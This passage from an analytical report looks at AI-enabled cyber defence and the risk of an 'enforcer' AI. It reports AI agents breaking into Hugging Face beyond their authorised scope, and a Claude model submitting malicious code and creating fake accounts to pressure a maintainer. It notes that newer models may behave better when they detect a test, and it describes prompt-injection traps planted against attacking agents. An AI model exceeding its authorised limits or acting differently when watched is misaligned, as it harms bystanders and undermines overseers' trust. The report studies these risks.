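Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because these organisations might use the model for other purposes or pass it on. Those customers include the agencies most likely to run a government's enforcer AI. If the agencies built it from an open-weight model instead, none of the programme's conditions would apply.

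### A model that strays less often

OpenAI's November release is the best evidence that greater access doesn't have to bring greater freedom to act. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that finds and tests security flaws within limits set by researchers. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as highly severe.

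OpenAI drew on the Hugging Face intrusion to design a test of whether a model stays within its limits. The test gives the model a difficult task in an environment with services that are easy to break into but off limits. GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked one of these services in 5.51% of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07% of runs, and in none when safety instructions were added.

In this case, a conflict led a developer to strengthen a restraint. After its models broke into a real company, OpenAI trained its next cyber model to avoid doing the same.

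A small rate can still matter when many agents are running. If 700 runs each had an independent 0.07% chance of going out of bounds, the chance of at least one violation would be about two in five. At the older model's rate, the same number of runs would produce nearly 40 violations on average. Agents that communicate, as those in the July intrusion did, might also persuade one another to break a rule, which would make the risk higher than this calculation suggests.

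### Harm from testing with safeguards lowered

The intrusion did limited harm to outsiders. The agents read five Hugging Face datasets connected with the test they were trying to pass, along with some technical records. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or datasets, but it had to rebuild machines and pay for a long investigation. OpenAI also found that its agents had used four accounts on four other services, and a few more during other tests. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, so Hugging Face had to detect and stop them alone.

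Other organisations had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed one in July, and the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed one too. Also in July, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cybersecurity safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

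The institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, found no resulting harm. The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also more often said they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real work.

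These incidents are at most a by-product of preparing defences, since the models involved weren't hunting rogue AI. Developers lower safeguards during such tests to find out how dangerous a model could be, and they use the results partly to decide what protection it needs.

They do matter for judging an enforcer. Like the Fudan systems that killed conflicting processes, Mythos 5 disregarded a bystander without having fought any rogue AI. An enforcer's developer would also have to test its hacking skills with at least some safeguards off, which could harm outsiders before it hunts any rogue AI.

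The developers don't seem to have become more tolerant of this harm. OpenAI shut down the prototype involved, restricted access to it and accepted slower research in exchange for stricter controls. An auditor would see rising tolerance if a company kept testing in the same way after several more such incidents.

### Prompt injection used against attackers

Defenders have also taken a technique from attackers. Prompt injection, the kind of attack in the *CoDeL* experiment, hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. Attackers use it to turn agents against their owners. But an attacking agent also has to read what it finds on its victim's computers, so a defender can leave instructions there for it.

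*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), by Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese, describes Mantis, a system that set up decoy services containing text written for an attacking language model. The text could keep the attacker busy on a pointless task or lead it to compromise the computer it was running on. Mantis succeeded in more than 95% of their tests. Also in autumn 2024, researchers at Palisade Research used hidden instructions in decoy servers to detect AI agents among ordinary automated attacks. In 2025 a team at Ben-Gurion University tested a wider collection of such traps, which confuse, delay or expose an agent.

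Decoys would probably have helped Hugging Face. Lee recommends fake accounts, passwords and servers because AI agents have trouble telling them from real ones. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake password, so any attempt to use one is a clear warning. The signals Hugging Face had were faint, and its monitoring failed to connect them in time.

Distracting an attacker on the defender's own network adds little to the four traits. It uses stealth, but only against the intruder. Striking back at the computer the attacker is using is riskier, because in July that computer belonged to someone who was already a victim.

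This technique may also become less effective. Developers are trying to make agents ignore hidden instructions, to protect people who use them for email or shopping, and this would protect attackers too. Defenders face the same risk, because their AI system could come across hidden instructions while reading thousands of lines written by an intruder.

### The swarmchasers

Volunteers known as swarmchasers have much less power to hunt rogue AI. KASU's *Swarmchaser describes hunting down rogue AI bots* (2026) describes them as people who search the internet for AI systems that have escaped their creators' restrictions. The volunteers follow the traces that agents leave in public records and publish what they find.

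This can work because agents also use public services. OpenAI's agents, for example, used websites where anyone can post text. A volunteer who finds traces of an agent on such a site can tell the site's operator, the AI company or the owner of an affected machine without breaking into anything. The people who wrote Welchia and Hajime were also outsiders, but they took control of the machines.

The swarmchasers' method has limits. A careful rogue AI might leave few public traces, and publishing a discovery could warn it to move. Volunteers could also mistake a company's legitimate agent for a rogue one and damage the company's reputation, although other people can check a public accusation. They can't remove anything themselves, so they depend on owners, or on the police obtaining a court order as the FBI did against PlugX.

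### Access and freedom to act

The table separates access to dangerous material from the four traits, which concern what a defender does.

| | Hugging Face's defence | Programmes for verified users | Prompt injection against attackers | Swarmchasers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to dangerous material | Much greater after the switch to GLM-5.2 | Much greater, especially in the higher tiers | Some: defenders write hostile instructions | Little needed |
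| Speed | Faster analysis; no clear loss of human approval | Faster work; OpenAI encourages review of risky actions | Traps work without approval each time | No direct action against agents |
| Stealth | No known hiding from owners | Depends on the tier; tests need permission | Hides traps from the intruder | Publish their findings |
| Resource seizure | None on its own network; unclear for the outside computer | Only authorised systems | None with decoys; possible when striking back | None |
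| Collateral damage | None reported | Possible if a model strays | Low with decoys; higher when striking back | Possible false accusations |

The largest change is in the first row. Defenders gained access to material and skills that had been mostly out of reach, but little freedom to use them on other people's machines. The one possible exception at Hugging Face involved copying logs from the outside computer as evidence.

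Greater access could still make it easier for an agency to widen its targets later. An agency whose AI refuses to attack anything would need a different model before it could break into strangers' computers, while one with a model like GPT-6 Cyber, which attacks the systems its operators authorise, would only need to add those computers to the list. The model could then stay within its limits the whole time, even as the agency widened them. An auditor would need to check who can change the list and whether the owners of the machines on it have agreed.
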